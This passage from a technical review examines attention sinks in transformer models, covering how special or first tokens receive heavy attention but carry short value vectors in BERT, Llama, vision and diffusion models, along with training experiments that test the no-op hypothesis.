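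Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the singular values of f in randomly selected heads. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions. In each head, the largest was at least 1.8 times the smallest. The vectors entering f varied less, with lengths typically between 0.88 and 1.12 times the mean, so the researchers concluded that f is the main source of the variation.

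That comparison is between the extremes of one quantity and the typical range of another. The longest input vector in layer 7 is 1.9 times as long as the shortest, and in layer 12 it is eight times as long. A better reason to accept the paper's conclusion is that a head reduces each token's 768 numbers to 64, and so discards most directions. The smallest singular value in the comparison must leave those directions out. A token's vector can have ordinary length but lie mainly in the discarded directions, in which case its transformed vector is short. The value bias can also cancel part of what remains.

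Judging by layer 7, this seems to happen to [SEP]. [SEP] receives over half of all attention in that layer, as it does in some others, and the vectors entering layer 7 vary less in length than those entering any other layer. Their average length is 21.64, and the shortest in the data is 11.87. If the transformed vector of [SEP] in this layer is less than about half the average length, the head's matrices or bias must be responsible for part of the difference.

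### Frequent words

The tokens with short vectors, [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas, are all very common, and Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that BERT limits the contribution of common, uninformative tokens in general. They ranked tokens by frequency, with the most common first, using a reconstruction of BERT's training data because Google had not released the original. They averaged each token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector over all 144 heads.

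The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06 in the appendix, and −0.08 in the main text of an early version. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT reduces the influence of common tokens by shortening their vectors, without giving them less attention.

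Leaving out special tokens, periods and commas lowers the correlation with vector length only slightly, to 0.69, but raises the correlation with attention weight to 0.28. Among ordinary words, rarer ones get somewhat more attention. In the full data, heavy attention to a few extremely common tokens hides this pattern.

The correlation of 0.69 also complicates the no-op reading. If more common words have shorter vectors even among ordinary words, a token can have a short vector without being a sink. Frequency might explain part of why [SEP]'s vector is short, while the no-op hypothesis explains why heads attend to it so heavily. Common words also tend to be grammatical words with little content, so the correlation can't show whether frequency itself shortens the vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues cautioned that averaging over all heads may hide differences between them.

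### Translation models and other encoders

In the same paper, Kobayashi and colleagues studied a transformer that translates German into English. As its decoder writes the English words, it attends to the German ones, and its heads give heavy weights to the end-of-sentence token, whose transformed vectors are short, like those of [SEP] in BERT. This affects how well attention can match words across the two languages. For each English word that the decoder had just received, they picked the German word with the highest score, then compared the matches with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using norm-weighted attention, averaged over five training runs. Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. In a version of the transformer with eight heads per layer instead of four, the error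 rate was 38.7% using attention weights and 26.3% using norm-weighted attention. The BERT experiments had no outside standard like the human annotations, so the translation results are better evidence that norm-weighted attention is the more accurate measure.

The follow-up *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) covered 32 encoders, including BERT in five sizes, 25 training runs of BERT-base, and two sizes of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a revised training procedure. It reported that attention weights and transformed vectors offset each other on certain tokens in these models, and that most of the paper's findings held across the variants.

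The main question was how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. The mixing ratio measures this by dividing the length of the other tokens' contribution by the sum of that length and the length of the token's own contribution. The table gives the average ratio for each way of measuring it.

| Measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
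| Norm-weighted attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Norms, including the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, including the residual stream and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

At a ratio of 22.3%, the vector a token keeps is about 3.5 times as long as the vector the other tokens add. Since an attention layer in BERT adds fairly little to the residual stream on average, a head can leave a token nearly unchanged even when it isn't attending to [SEP]. To show that attending to [SEP] makes a head a no-op, one would need to show that the head's output is shorter than usual for that head.

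Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated the comparison in CodeBERT, an encoder for program code with RoBERTa's architecture, using 5,000 snippets each of Java and Python. CodeBERT's opening token, the counterpart of [CLS], received the most attention in layers 2 to 4. Attention to its closing token, the counterpart of [SEP], peaked between layers 5 and 7. Under norm-weighted attention, both tokens contributed less than the names of variables and functions. The study replicated the layer plots but did not include rank correlations.

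They also tested whether heavily weighted pairs of tokens share a parent in the code's syntax tree. In layer 2, the best head's agreement was 54.8% using attention weights and 83.4% using norm-weighted attention, and most other layers also improved. However, they counted only pairs above a fixed threshold of 0.3, after rescaling the norms from 0 to 1, so the two percentages may be based on very different numbers of pairs. Part of the gain may also come from special tokens falling below the threshold, since they have no place in a syntax tree.

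### Outlier dimensions and attention to [SEP]

Vector norms show why heavy attention to [SEP] adds little, but not how [SEP] comes to receive that attention. Later work traced the attention to a few of the 768 numbers in each token's vector. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified outlier dimensions, which are positions in the vector where the layer normalisation parameters are unusually large throughout the model. It found them in six models of the BERT family, and disabling them severely reduced performance.

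Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, confirmed that disabling dimensions 308 and 381 of BERT-base impairs the model. Disabling both means setting 48 of its 110 million parameters to zero. This cut accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect.

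Disabling the outliers also changed the attention maps. In an example from layer 10, the vertical stripes disappeared. Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with larger values in these dimensions tended to receive more attention from all other tokens, though the relationship varied by layer and was negative in some of the first and last layers. These values were also related to how common a token was in the training data. RoBERTa showed similar patterns.

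These results don't show that the model fails because it can no longer attend to special tokens, since setting an outlier dimension to zero also changes the residual stream and the queries, keys and values in every later layer. Puccetti and colleagues present the link between the lost stripes and the lost accuracy as a hypothesis.

To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models and disabled the most damaging outlier in each. In the first, [SEP] followed every sentence, and accuracy on the same task fell from 79.6% to 66.9%. In the second, [SEP] appeared only once every 256 tokens, about ten times less often, and accuracy fell further, from 79.2% to 47.4%. In the third, they replaced many occurrences of common words with rare ones, and accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

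The overall distribution of word frequencies therefore seems to matter more than the frequency of [SEP]. But the model with fewer common words also started out worse, which may account for part of its smaller drop. Puccetti and colleagues left open whether special tokens are linked to the outliers because of their role or their frequency.

Maruta and Matsuzaki (2024) provide the most direct evidence on [SEP] in *自己注意機構のアテンション重みが特定の種類のトークンに集中する現象と外れ値次元の関係*, a Japanese study of how outlier dimensions relate to the concentration of attention on certain tokens. An attention score is a dot product, so the part that differs between attended tokens is exactly a sum of terms, one for each dimension of the attended token's vector. Maruta and Matsuzaki computed these terms for 100 sentences in BERT-base.

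In layer 6, dimension 381 added between 18.0 and 44.9 to the score of [SEP], depending on the head, but only 1.3 to 3.2 to the scores of ordinary tokens. BERT divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so the difference of 41.7 in the head with the largest gap becomes 5.2. With everything else equal, this dimension alone would give [SEP] about 180 times (e^5.2) the weight of an ordinary token in that head, and about 8 times the weight in the head with the smallest gap. Dimension 308 adds to the effect in most heads by lowering the scores of other tokens but not that of [SEP].

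In layer 12, dimension 180 similarly added 3.6 to 14.7 to the scores of [SEP], periods and commas, and no more than 1.2 to those of ordinary tokens. In layer 2, dimension 308 raised the scores of [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation by similar amounts, so it can't explain why [CLS] receives the most attention in the early layers. Maruta and Matsuzaki suggest that several other dimensions together produce this.

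These calculations concern queries and keys, so they explain the large weights but not the short transformed vectors. In the middle layers, [SEP] has a very large value in dimension 381, which raises its score in every head. If the value matrices used that dimension as strongly as the key matrices do, [SEP] would probably have a long transformed vector too. Its short vector suggests that the value matrices barely use the dimension or that other terms cancel its effect. Neither Puccetti and colleagues nor Maruta and Matsuzaki tested this.

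## Measurements in large language models and vision models

In text-generating models, the first token, rather than [SEP], receives heavy attention, and its vectors are also short. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, illustrated this in Llama 3.1-8B with a beginning-of-text token followed by "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the beginning-of-text token drew a large part of the attention in several heads. Over all layers and heads, its vectors were much shorter on average than those of the other tokens. Guo and colleagues call this a value-state drain. They measured length after applying the output matrix, so the arbitrary scale of value vectors does not affect the result. One short prompt is limited evidence, but the appendix repeats the plots for other inputs.

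The first token's running vector, by contrast, is much longer than those of other tokens from layer 1 to layer 30. Llama normalises each running vector before the attention layer, which removes the difference in length but keeps the direction. If a few huge coordinates make up most of the first token's vector, they still do so after normalisation, and the other coordinates shrink towards zero. A value matrix that barely uses the huge coordinates then produces a short vector. This would be the same arrangement suggested above for dimension 381 in BERT.

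Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the size of the difference in five models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B. They ran Wikipedia and web texts of up to 1,024 tokens through each model. In every head, they divided the length of the first token's value vector by the median length in that head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in all five models. (The paper summarises this as three to ten times shorter, but a ratio of 0.05 means twenty times shorter.)

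Unlike the BERT correlations, this comparison is within heads, so it rules out the possibility that the first token's vectors look short only because the layers that attend to it most produce short vectors in general. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that the other tokens' vectors differ fairly little in length within a head, as in BERT, so the first token is an exception. They measured the lengths before applying the output matrix, which makes the exact ratios less certain.

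### The direction of the first token's vector

In all five models, the first token's value vector had a median cosine similarity of about −0.1 to −0.2 with the value vectors of other tokens. Between the value vectors of two ordinary tokens, the median was about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. Cunningham and Cirone found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B after applying the output matrix, with cos-similarities of about −0.2 between the first token and the others and about 0.2 between two ordinary tokens.

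A cosine of −0.2 is an angle of about 102 degrees, close to a right angle. But the first token's vector points further away from the direction ordinary tokens have in common than from any one of their vectors. If many vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.2 with each other, their average has a length of √0.2, or about 0.45. The first token's cosine with that average is then −0.2/0.45, or about −0.45.

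The common part matters most when a head spreads its remaining weight thinly over many tokens, because the parts that differ between tokens largely cancel while the common part adds up. Cunningham and Cirone propose that the first token's vector offsets this build-up.

As a rough example, suppose ordinary vectors have a length of 1, the first token's vector has a length of 0.2, and the head gives the first token a weight of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly. The ordinary tokens add about 0.13 in their common direction, and the first token removes 0.06 of that, nearly half. However, the first token also adds 0.13 at right angles to that direction, so the output points in a different direction but has a length of 0.14, about the same as without the first token.

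Cunningham and Cirone also studied how the length of a head's output depends on the weight of the first token. As in the formula for the gate, the output is αf(x₁) + (1 − α)ȳ, where ȳ is the head's mixture of the other tokens. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, they found that two quantities stay roughly constant from token to token: the length of ȳ, which they call κ, and its dot product with the first token's vector, γ. This gives

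‖y‖² ≈ α²‖f(x₁)‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

According to this formula, the output is shortest at some weight below 1, then grows again. Cunningham and Cirone argue that this contradicts the view that the sink is only an off switch. If it were, the output should shrink steadily as the weight approaches 1. They attribute the effect to the first token's opposing direction.

The paper's algebra gives a weaker condition. The output's length reaches its minimum at a weight below 1 whenever the cosine between f(x₁) and ȳ is less than the length of f(x₁) divided by that of ȳ, so a first token at right angles to the others would also produce such a minimum. When the first token's vector is short, the effect is small, and most of the reduction in the output's length comes from giving that short vector a large weight. With κ equal to 1, a length of 0.2 and a cosine of −0.45, the output has a length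 of 0.20 when the first token has all the weight, and the minimum is 0.16, at a weight of 0.89. At right angles, the minimum is just under 0.20, at a weight of 0.96.

Mudarisov and colleagues tested the effect of direction and length together. They took the tokens with the largest attention weights in a head and scored how closely their weighted vectors cluster around their sum, compared with the vectors of tokens outside the set. With 16 tokens per set in Llama-3.2-1B, the score was about 0.6 for sets that excluded the first token and 0.15 for sets that included it. The heads and texts in these two cases may differ in other ways, as the paper notes, so the first token's vector may not explain the whole gap.

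### The first token's share of the output

The table shows Cunningham and Cirone's averages for the first token over all layers, heads and updated positions, measured on texts from a collection of educational web pages.

| Measure | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 |
| Signed contribution to the layer's output | 0.243 | 0.142 |

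The paper also lists a 3B model, but all three figures for that model match the 8B model's to three decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so the 3B row adds no evidence.

In the 8B model, the first token receives 71% of the attention but supplies 14% of the layer's output. According to the paper, accounting for the direction of vectors as well as their length reduces the first token's share further than accounting for length alone, in every model. This is true of the 8B model, but in the 1B model the share rises from 14.7% to 24.3%.

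The paper doesn't state whether it rescaled norm-weighted attention to sum to 1 for each updated token. If it didn't, 0.159 is an average length, not a share. If the figures are shares, the first token's vector is about 8% as long as an ordinary token's in the 8B model and 10% as long in the 1B model. These are crude estimates from averages, but both fall within the range that Mudarisov and colleagues measured, which suggests that the figures are shares.

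The first token's signed contribution can be positive even though its vector opposes those of other tokens, because the measure compares the token's term with an output that includes that term. When a head puts nearly all its weight on the first token, the other tokens add little, so the output points in the first token's direction. The average of 0.142 can therefore combine large positive contributions in some places with negative ones in others.

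A small share of the total can still be the largest single contribution. For each updated token, Mudarisov and colleagues found the token with the largest product of attention weight and value-vector length. They then sorted heads by whether that token was most often the first token, the token being updated or some other token. The table shows the results for web text, and those for Wikipedia differ by less than five percentage points.

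| Model | First token | Token being updated | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.9% | 6.5% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0% | 11.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 6.0% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 35.4% | 14.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 50.7% | 17.2% | 32.1% |

In 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B, the first token usually has the largest product of attention weight and vector length, even though its vectors are short. For example, if its weight is 0.7 and its vector is a tenth of the ordinary length, an ordinary token would need a weight of 0.07 to match it, which is almost a quarter of the remaining weight. Weighting by length greatly lowers the first token's total but often leaves it ranked first.

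These measurements can't establish whether a short vector has an effect. The first token adds nearly the same vector to most tokens in a text, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. Those layers may depend on the vector or be unaffected by it, and its length and direction would be the same in either case. Researchers have to change the vector and observe the model's output to find out which is true.

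### Weight, length and direction as predictors

Cunningham and Cirone examined how much each factor of a signed contribution (weight, length relative to the output, and direction) matters in Llama-3.1-8B. For every combination of one or two factors, they fitted the signed contributions as a constant times the product of those factors and calculated the share of the variance explained. All three factors together would explain all of the variance, by definition. Each fit used five million sampled values from 32 texts.

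| Factors included | First token | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Direction | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Weight × direction | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Relative length × direction | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

For tokens other than the first, the attention weight alone explains just under half of the variance. Adding relative length raises the explained share to 0.579, but adding direction raises it to 0.834. Norm-weighted attention therefore improves on attention weights for these tokens, but it omits direction, which is more informative than length.

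The order reverses when the first token is included. Over all tokens, the attention weight explains only 0.055 of the variance, because the largest weights go to the first token, which contributes little. Accounting for relative length corrects most of this and raises the figure to 0.489, while accounting for direction raises it to 0.305. This fits the results for BERT, where the correction for length mattered most for special tokens.

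For the first token alone, the weight explains 0.079 of the variance, and length and direction together explain 0.725. Cunningham and Cirone conclude that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention weight. This conclusion is too strong, because a factor that barely varies can't explain much variance, however much the result depends on it. If the first token's weight were always 0.7, it would explain none of the variation in the token's contributions, but setting it to zero would still remove them.

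The figure of 0.725 also reflects the length of the layer's output, which is in the denominator of relative length. Within a head and a text, the first token's vector never changes, so its relative length varies only with the output's length. The regressions for the first token therefore mostly describe differences between outputs and between heads.

The results barely changed on a set of school mathematics problems, where length and direction explained 0.689 of the variance for the first token, and weight and direction explained 0.863 for the other tokens.

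### Concentration without the first token

The first token also distorts measures of how selective a head is. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention. Cunningham and Cirone computed average entropies for LLaMA-8B with and without the first token. They took the absolute values of signed contributions and rescaled them to sum to 1.

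| Measure | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Signed contributions | 1.79 | 2.27 |

If the entropies use natural logarithms, 1.21 corresponds to an even split over about three tokens and 2.61 to one over about fourteen. Much of the apparent focus in the attention maps is attention to the first token, and the heads spread the rest much more widely.

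Without the first token, weighting by length lowers the entropy only from 2.61 to 2.58, because ordinary vectors have similar lengths within a head and the correction hardly changes their relative contributions. Taking direction into account as well lowers the entropy to 2.27, equivalent to equal weights on about ten tokens. Tokens whose vectors are at right angles to the output lose most of their share, so the weight is concentrated on fewer tokens. The 1B model shows the same pattern, with an entropy for attention weights of 1.40 with the first token and 2.42 without it.

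### Diffusion and multimodal models

In a text-generating model, the sink is usually the first token, so its short vectors could in principle come from its position rather than from its being a sink. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate these explanations, because every token can attend to every other and the sinks move from round to round. The sink is often one of the masked positions still to be filled.

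Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 value vectors from sinks and 10,000 from other tokens while running LLaDA and Dream on mathematics and programming problems. The sinks' vectors averaged 31% of the length of the others in LLaDA and 40% in Dream. Sinks therefore have short value vectors even when their positions in the text are not fixed.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the models select tokens with short vectors as sinks, but the comparison doesn't establish that the vectors were short before the tokens became sinks. A masked position has no word of its own, so its value vector might be short whether or not it attracts attention. Comparing masked positions that are sinks with those that aren't would separate these explanations. The differences seem smaller than in the text-generating models, though a ratio of two averages is a different measure from a median of ratios within heads.

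In multimodal models, it is difficult to decide which tokens count as sinks. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* compared two criteria in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text together. Under the first, which comes from language models, a token is a sink if its running vector has a coordinate whose size is more than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median. This usually picks out one dominant token per layer. The second, from work on models that combine images and text, compares a few fixed coordinates with the typical size of the token's own coordinates. In the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, it labelled most tokens as sinks, including tokens that depicted an object named in the user's question.

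An average over the second group would describe ordinary tokens more than sinks. The paper therefore adopted the first criterion and found that the sinks' value vectors were substantially shorter than those of other tokens. The coordinates of these vectors were not uniformly small, so some structure remains in them. The sinks' keys were also short, but they produced high attention scores because they pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries.

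### Two groups of sinks in vision models

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and usually adds a [CLS] token. Fesser and colleagues found that [CLS] is the main sink in the early layers of several such models, while individual patches are the main sinks in the deeper layers. The models included two sizes of DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels, and a version of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. In the large DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

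For every sink in DINOv2-G, the largest version, they then measured the length of the sink's value vector relative to those of other tokens in the same head, and the stable rank of the head's output over all the tokens it updates. The output matrix is the table of vectors that the head adds, and its stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The stable rank equals 1 when every token receives a multiple of the same vector.

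The sinks formed two groups. In the early and middle layers, their vectors were less than 0.2 times the usual length, as in the language models. In the deeper layers, their vectors had ordinary lengths, and the stable rank was close to 1. Fesser and colleagues call the second pattern a broadcast, in which a sink adds the same sizeable vector to many tokens. Heads with the same vertical stripe in their attention maps can therefore add almost nothing or a good deal.

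The stable rank is weaker evidence of a broadcast than the vector's length. If nearly all tokens give most of their attention to one token with a vector of ordinary length, their updates must be close to multiples of that vector. A stable rank near 1 therefore confirms that the sink dominates the output, but not that the vector carries information about the image, since it could be almost the same for every image. DINOv2 also has value biases, so the measured lengths depend on the choice of origin, and a vector of ordinary length could be a constant resting point.

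The description of the plot is also inconsistent. The main text attributes the two groups to DINOv2-G, while the caption names a version of that model with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In that version, four registers receive nearly all the attention that would otherwise go to [CLS] and patch sinks. Most register sinks have short vectors, but some have vectors of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues also found both groups in OpenAI's large CLIP model, so the evidence for the distinction doesn't come only from DINOv2.

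The researchers counted both kinds of sink in a vision transformer that they trained themselves, with 24 layers of 16 heads. A head counted as having a sink if at least 90% of tokens gave at least half of their attention to the same token. Excluding the first layer, an average of 0.45 of the 368 heads had a sink in each image. This includes 0.25 heads with a sink vector at most 0.2 times the usual length, 0.09 with one at least half the usual length, and 0.11 in between. When all tokens had to give at least half of their attention to the same token, the number of short-vector sinks fell to 0.02 or less per image. Strong sinks were rare in this model, whereas the first token in LLaMA-8B receives 71% of all attention.

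## Training experiments on why sink tokens get small values

Measurements of trained models show that large attention weights and small value vectors occur together, but not how training produces the combination. Small models trained on artificial tasks are useful for studying this because researchers know when a head should act and when it shouldn't. Larger training runs can then test the no-op hypothesis, which holds that heads attend to sinks only as a way of doing nothing. If the hypothesis is correct, sinks should disappear when heads have another way to switch off.

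### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo and colleagues built a task in which an attention head helps with some predictions and can only harm others. Each sequence starts with a beginning-of-text token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Three of these characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. The character after a trigger repeats the one before it, so "he" is followed by another "h". The character after any of the other 61 is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and match those in a sample of Shakespeare.

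The model has a single layer, with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer can use only the current position, which is enough to predict what follows an ordinary character. Predicting what follows a trigger requires the character before the trigger, which only the attention head can retrieve.

After 10,000 training steps, the model's predictions were nearly optimal. Triggers attended to the character before them, while ordinary characters attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, predictions after ordinary characters were unaffected, but predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing. They call the head active on triggers and dormant on other characters.

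### How weight and length reinforce each other

To copy characters after triggers, the head needs value vectors that identify those characters. After an ordinary character, any such vector distorts a prediction that the feed-forward layer already gets right. Training can reduce this distortion by moving attention to the beginning-of-text token. That token's value vector then supplies most of the head's output, so training also removes the parts of the vector that distort the prediction. Once the vector is harmless, moving more attention to the token reduces the distortion further.

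Guo and colleagues analysed this process in a simplified model. Suppose a text has n characters after the beginning-of-text token, each with an attention score of zero, and their value vectors add up to u. If the beginning-of-text token has score s and value vector b, the head's output for an ordinary character is

y = (eˢb + u) / (eˢ + n)

The model adds y directly to its scores for the 64 possible next characters. Adding the same number to all 64 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so b is harmless if its entries are all equal, even if they aren't zero.

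They proved three results about this model:

- If b stays fixed at a vector with equal entries, s grows without limit, at roughly half the logarithm of training time.
- If s stays fixed at a large value, b converges to a vector with nearly equal entries. Training removes the differences between the entries but not their average, so a random starting vector shrinks to about 1/√64, or one eighth, of its initial length.
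- If both can change, the loss is at its minimum whenever b equals a vector with equal entries minus e⁻ˢu.

In the first result, the score s grows logarithmically with training time because the gradient that raises it shrinks as s grows. With a harmless b, the remaining damage is proportional to e⁻ˢ once s is large. Near the optimum, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the damage, so the gradient falls as e⁻²ˢ. Training ten times as long therefore adds only about 1.15 to s, which cuts the combined weight of the other tokens to about a third of its earlier value.

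The proofs assume that the feed-forward layer already predicts perfectly after ordinary characters, that the head has already learned its attention pattern for triggers, and that the other tokens' value vectors no longer change. They also assume the same mix of characters at every position, leave out layer normalisation and the loss on triggers, and replace training steps with a continuous process.

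Even under these assumptions, the results don't prove that training ends with a strong sink and a short vector. The first two results each hold one quantity fixed, and the third allows a minimum at any value of s, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. When the sink is weak, b reaches the minimum by cancelling the other tokens. If the sink has 50% of the attention, the part of b that matters must be as long as the average of the other value vectors and point the opposite way. If the sink has 99%, that part needs to be only about 1% as long as the average.

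Cancellation works in the simplified model because u is the same everywhere. In real text, u varies, so a fixed vector can cancel only its average. This is probably why the trained models ended up with a large s, which suppresses whatever the other tokens supply. Cunningham and Cirone, as well as Mudarisov and colleagues, measured opposing vectors at the first token of Llama models. These vectors could be a remnant of such cancellation.

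The first result also holds for a b of any norm if its entries are equal. A token therefore attracts more attention because its vector is harmless, and a small norm is one way to make it harmless.

### Testing the mechanism

If the softmax drives this process, replacing the softmax should stop it. Guo and colleagues trained the same model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. The model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, but attention to the beginning-of-text token stayed at zero and that token's value vector didn't shrink.

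The extreme length of sink tokens' running vectors seems to have a partly separate cause. In three-layer models, switching the training algorithm from Adam to plain gradient descent removed this extreme length, but the attention sinks remained. So a head can have a sink without the extreme running vectors seen in Llama.

Guo and colleagues also examined checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-7B, using the same two-sentence prompt as for Llama 3.1. In layer 24, attention to the first token and the full stops rose quickly, then levelled off at 90% to 100%. The value vectors of these tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while their attention scores were still rising. This suggests that heavy attention came before most of the shrinkage, though the evidence comes from only one layer and one prompt. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in language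 models inconclusive.

Guo and colleagues also found a head in Llama-2-7B that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on program code. Setting the head's whole output to zero made predictions much worse on code but barely changed them on Wikipedia. This result supports the no-op reading more directly than a short vector does, because the experiment measures the effect of everything the head adds.

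### Two tasks with the same attention map

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, one that requires a head to suppress its output and one that requires it to send information to every token. Both tasks use sequences of 32 random 64-dimensional vectors.

In the suppression task, a single head must output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the vectors of tokens on the other side. A head that is always off can't do this. In the tested runs, training produced a sink whose value vector approached zero length. The sink formed fastest when about half the tokens required zero output, but it also formed when 10% or 90% did. Training the head to shrink its output, rather than make it exactly zero, also produced a sink.

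Fesser and colleagues then trained a variant with one token set aside as a possible sink. This token drew 99.29% of attention during a no-op but only 1.22% when the head had to act, below the 3.13% of an even split. Replacing the sink's value vector with an ordinary token's, while keeping the attention weights fixed, raised the mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.500. Attending to the sink can therefore produce a large update, and only the sink's short value vector keeps the update small.

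In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the token that lies furthest along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. Most of the attention again goes to one token, but its value vectors are about as long as those of the other tokens, around 5.5. The update has a stable rank close to 1.

Fesser and colleagues tested whether the vector carries the selected token's content by replacing the second layer's vector with the corresponding one from another sequence. The output changed in close to the direction needed to broadcast the other sequence's content, with a cosine of 0.944. The same replacement in the first layer gave a cosine of only 0.162, although that layer also attended heavily to the selected token. In another solution the paper describes, the first layer broadcasts the content, so the task doesn't determine which layer does this.

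Both tasks produce a vertical stripe in the attention map for a single input, but comparing several inputs can help tell them apart. The suppression model's sink stays in one place, while the broadcast model's sink moves with the selected token. In a text-generating model, the first token attends only to itself, so it can broadcast a constant vector but not content from the rest of the text.

### Attention that can output zero

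In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) arrived at the no-op hypothesis while trying to make transformers more efficient. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with less precision, and it works badly when a few outliers are much larger than the rest. In BERT-base, more than 97% of the outliers in the outputs of two late feed-forward layers occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. In a head that they linked to these outliers, the same tokens received nearly all the attention and had small value vectors.

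They propose that to do nothing, a head must put almost no weight on ordinary tokens, which requires a large gap between the sink's score and the others. Layer normalisation limits the size of the head's input vectors, so the preceding feed-forward layer must produce extreme values to create the gap. The softmax never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap and enlarging these extreme values.

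They tested this with a clipped softmax, which stretches the attention weights slightly and then cuts them off at 0 and 1:

clip((ζ − γ) × softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

A negative γ sets small weights to exactly 0, and a ζ above 1 sets large weights to exactly 1. The table shows results for BERT-base trained from scratch on sequences of up to 128 tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

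| γ | ζ | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity after 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (ordinary softmax) | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| 0 | 1.03 | 741 | 4.49 | 1,469 |
| −0.003 | 1 | 688 | 4.46 | 636 |
| −0.03 | 1 | 20 | 4.41 | 4.55 |

Allowing attention weights of exactly one made no difference, and allowing weights of exactly zero removed the outliers only when γ was −0.03, not −0.003. This may be because γ sets a cutoff below which weights become zero. At −0.03, the cutoff is about 0.029. An even split over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008, so a head can output exactly zero by spreading its attention, without a sink. At −0.003, the cutoff is about 0.003. At least one of 128 weights must exceed that, so the head can't set them all to zero and still needs a token whose value vector adds little to the output.

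These figures measure outliers, so they support the no-op hypothesis only indirectly. Bondarenko and colleagues also proposed an explicit gate on each head's output, similar to the one in Qwen3-Next. Their gate adds less than 0.009% to the size of BERT-base. They report that it greatly reduced outliers without harming performance in BERT, the 125-million-parameter OPT language model, and a small vision transformer. The clipped softmax worked in BERT and the vision transformer but not in OPT, where predictions after quantisation were worse than with the ordinary softmax.

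In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average, using texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink. They also trained their own Llama-style model, with about 60 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 18% of heads had one at the end of training.

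Another possible cause is weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Gu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay raised the share of heads with sinks to 41%, but 15% of heads had one even without it. Weight decay therefore encourages sinks but isn't necessary for them. When it was very strong, the sinks disappeared and the model's predictions became much worse.

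Gu and colleagues describe the sink as acting like a key bias, which absorbs attention without contributing a value. The learned score in GPT-OSS is built to do the same, since it has no value vector attached. Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and doesn't make the weights sum to 1. Models of up to 1 billion parameters trained this way developed no sinks. A head in such a model can give every token a low weight, so it can contribute almost nothing without using a sink.

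*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) kept the softmax but added a gate to the attention output, much as Bondarenko and colleagues had proposed. It tested both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. Models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks when the gates depended on the token being updated and were often close to zero. This strongly supports the no-op account at a realistic scale, because the weights still had to sum to 1 and the gates removed only the need for a harmless token to attend to.

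### A dedicated sink token

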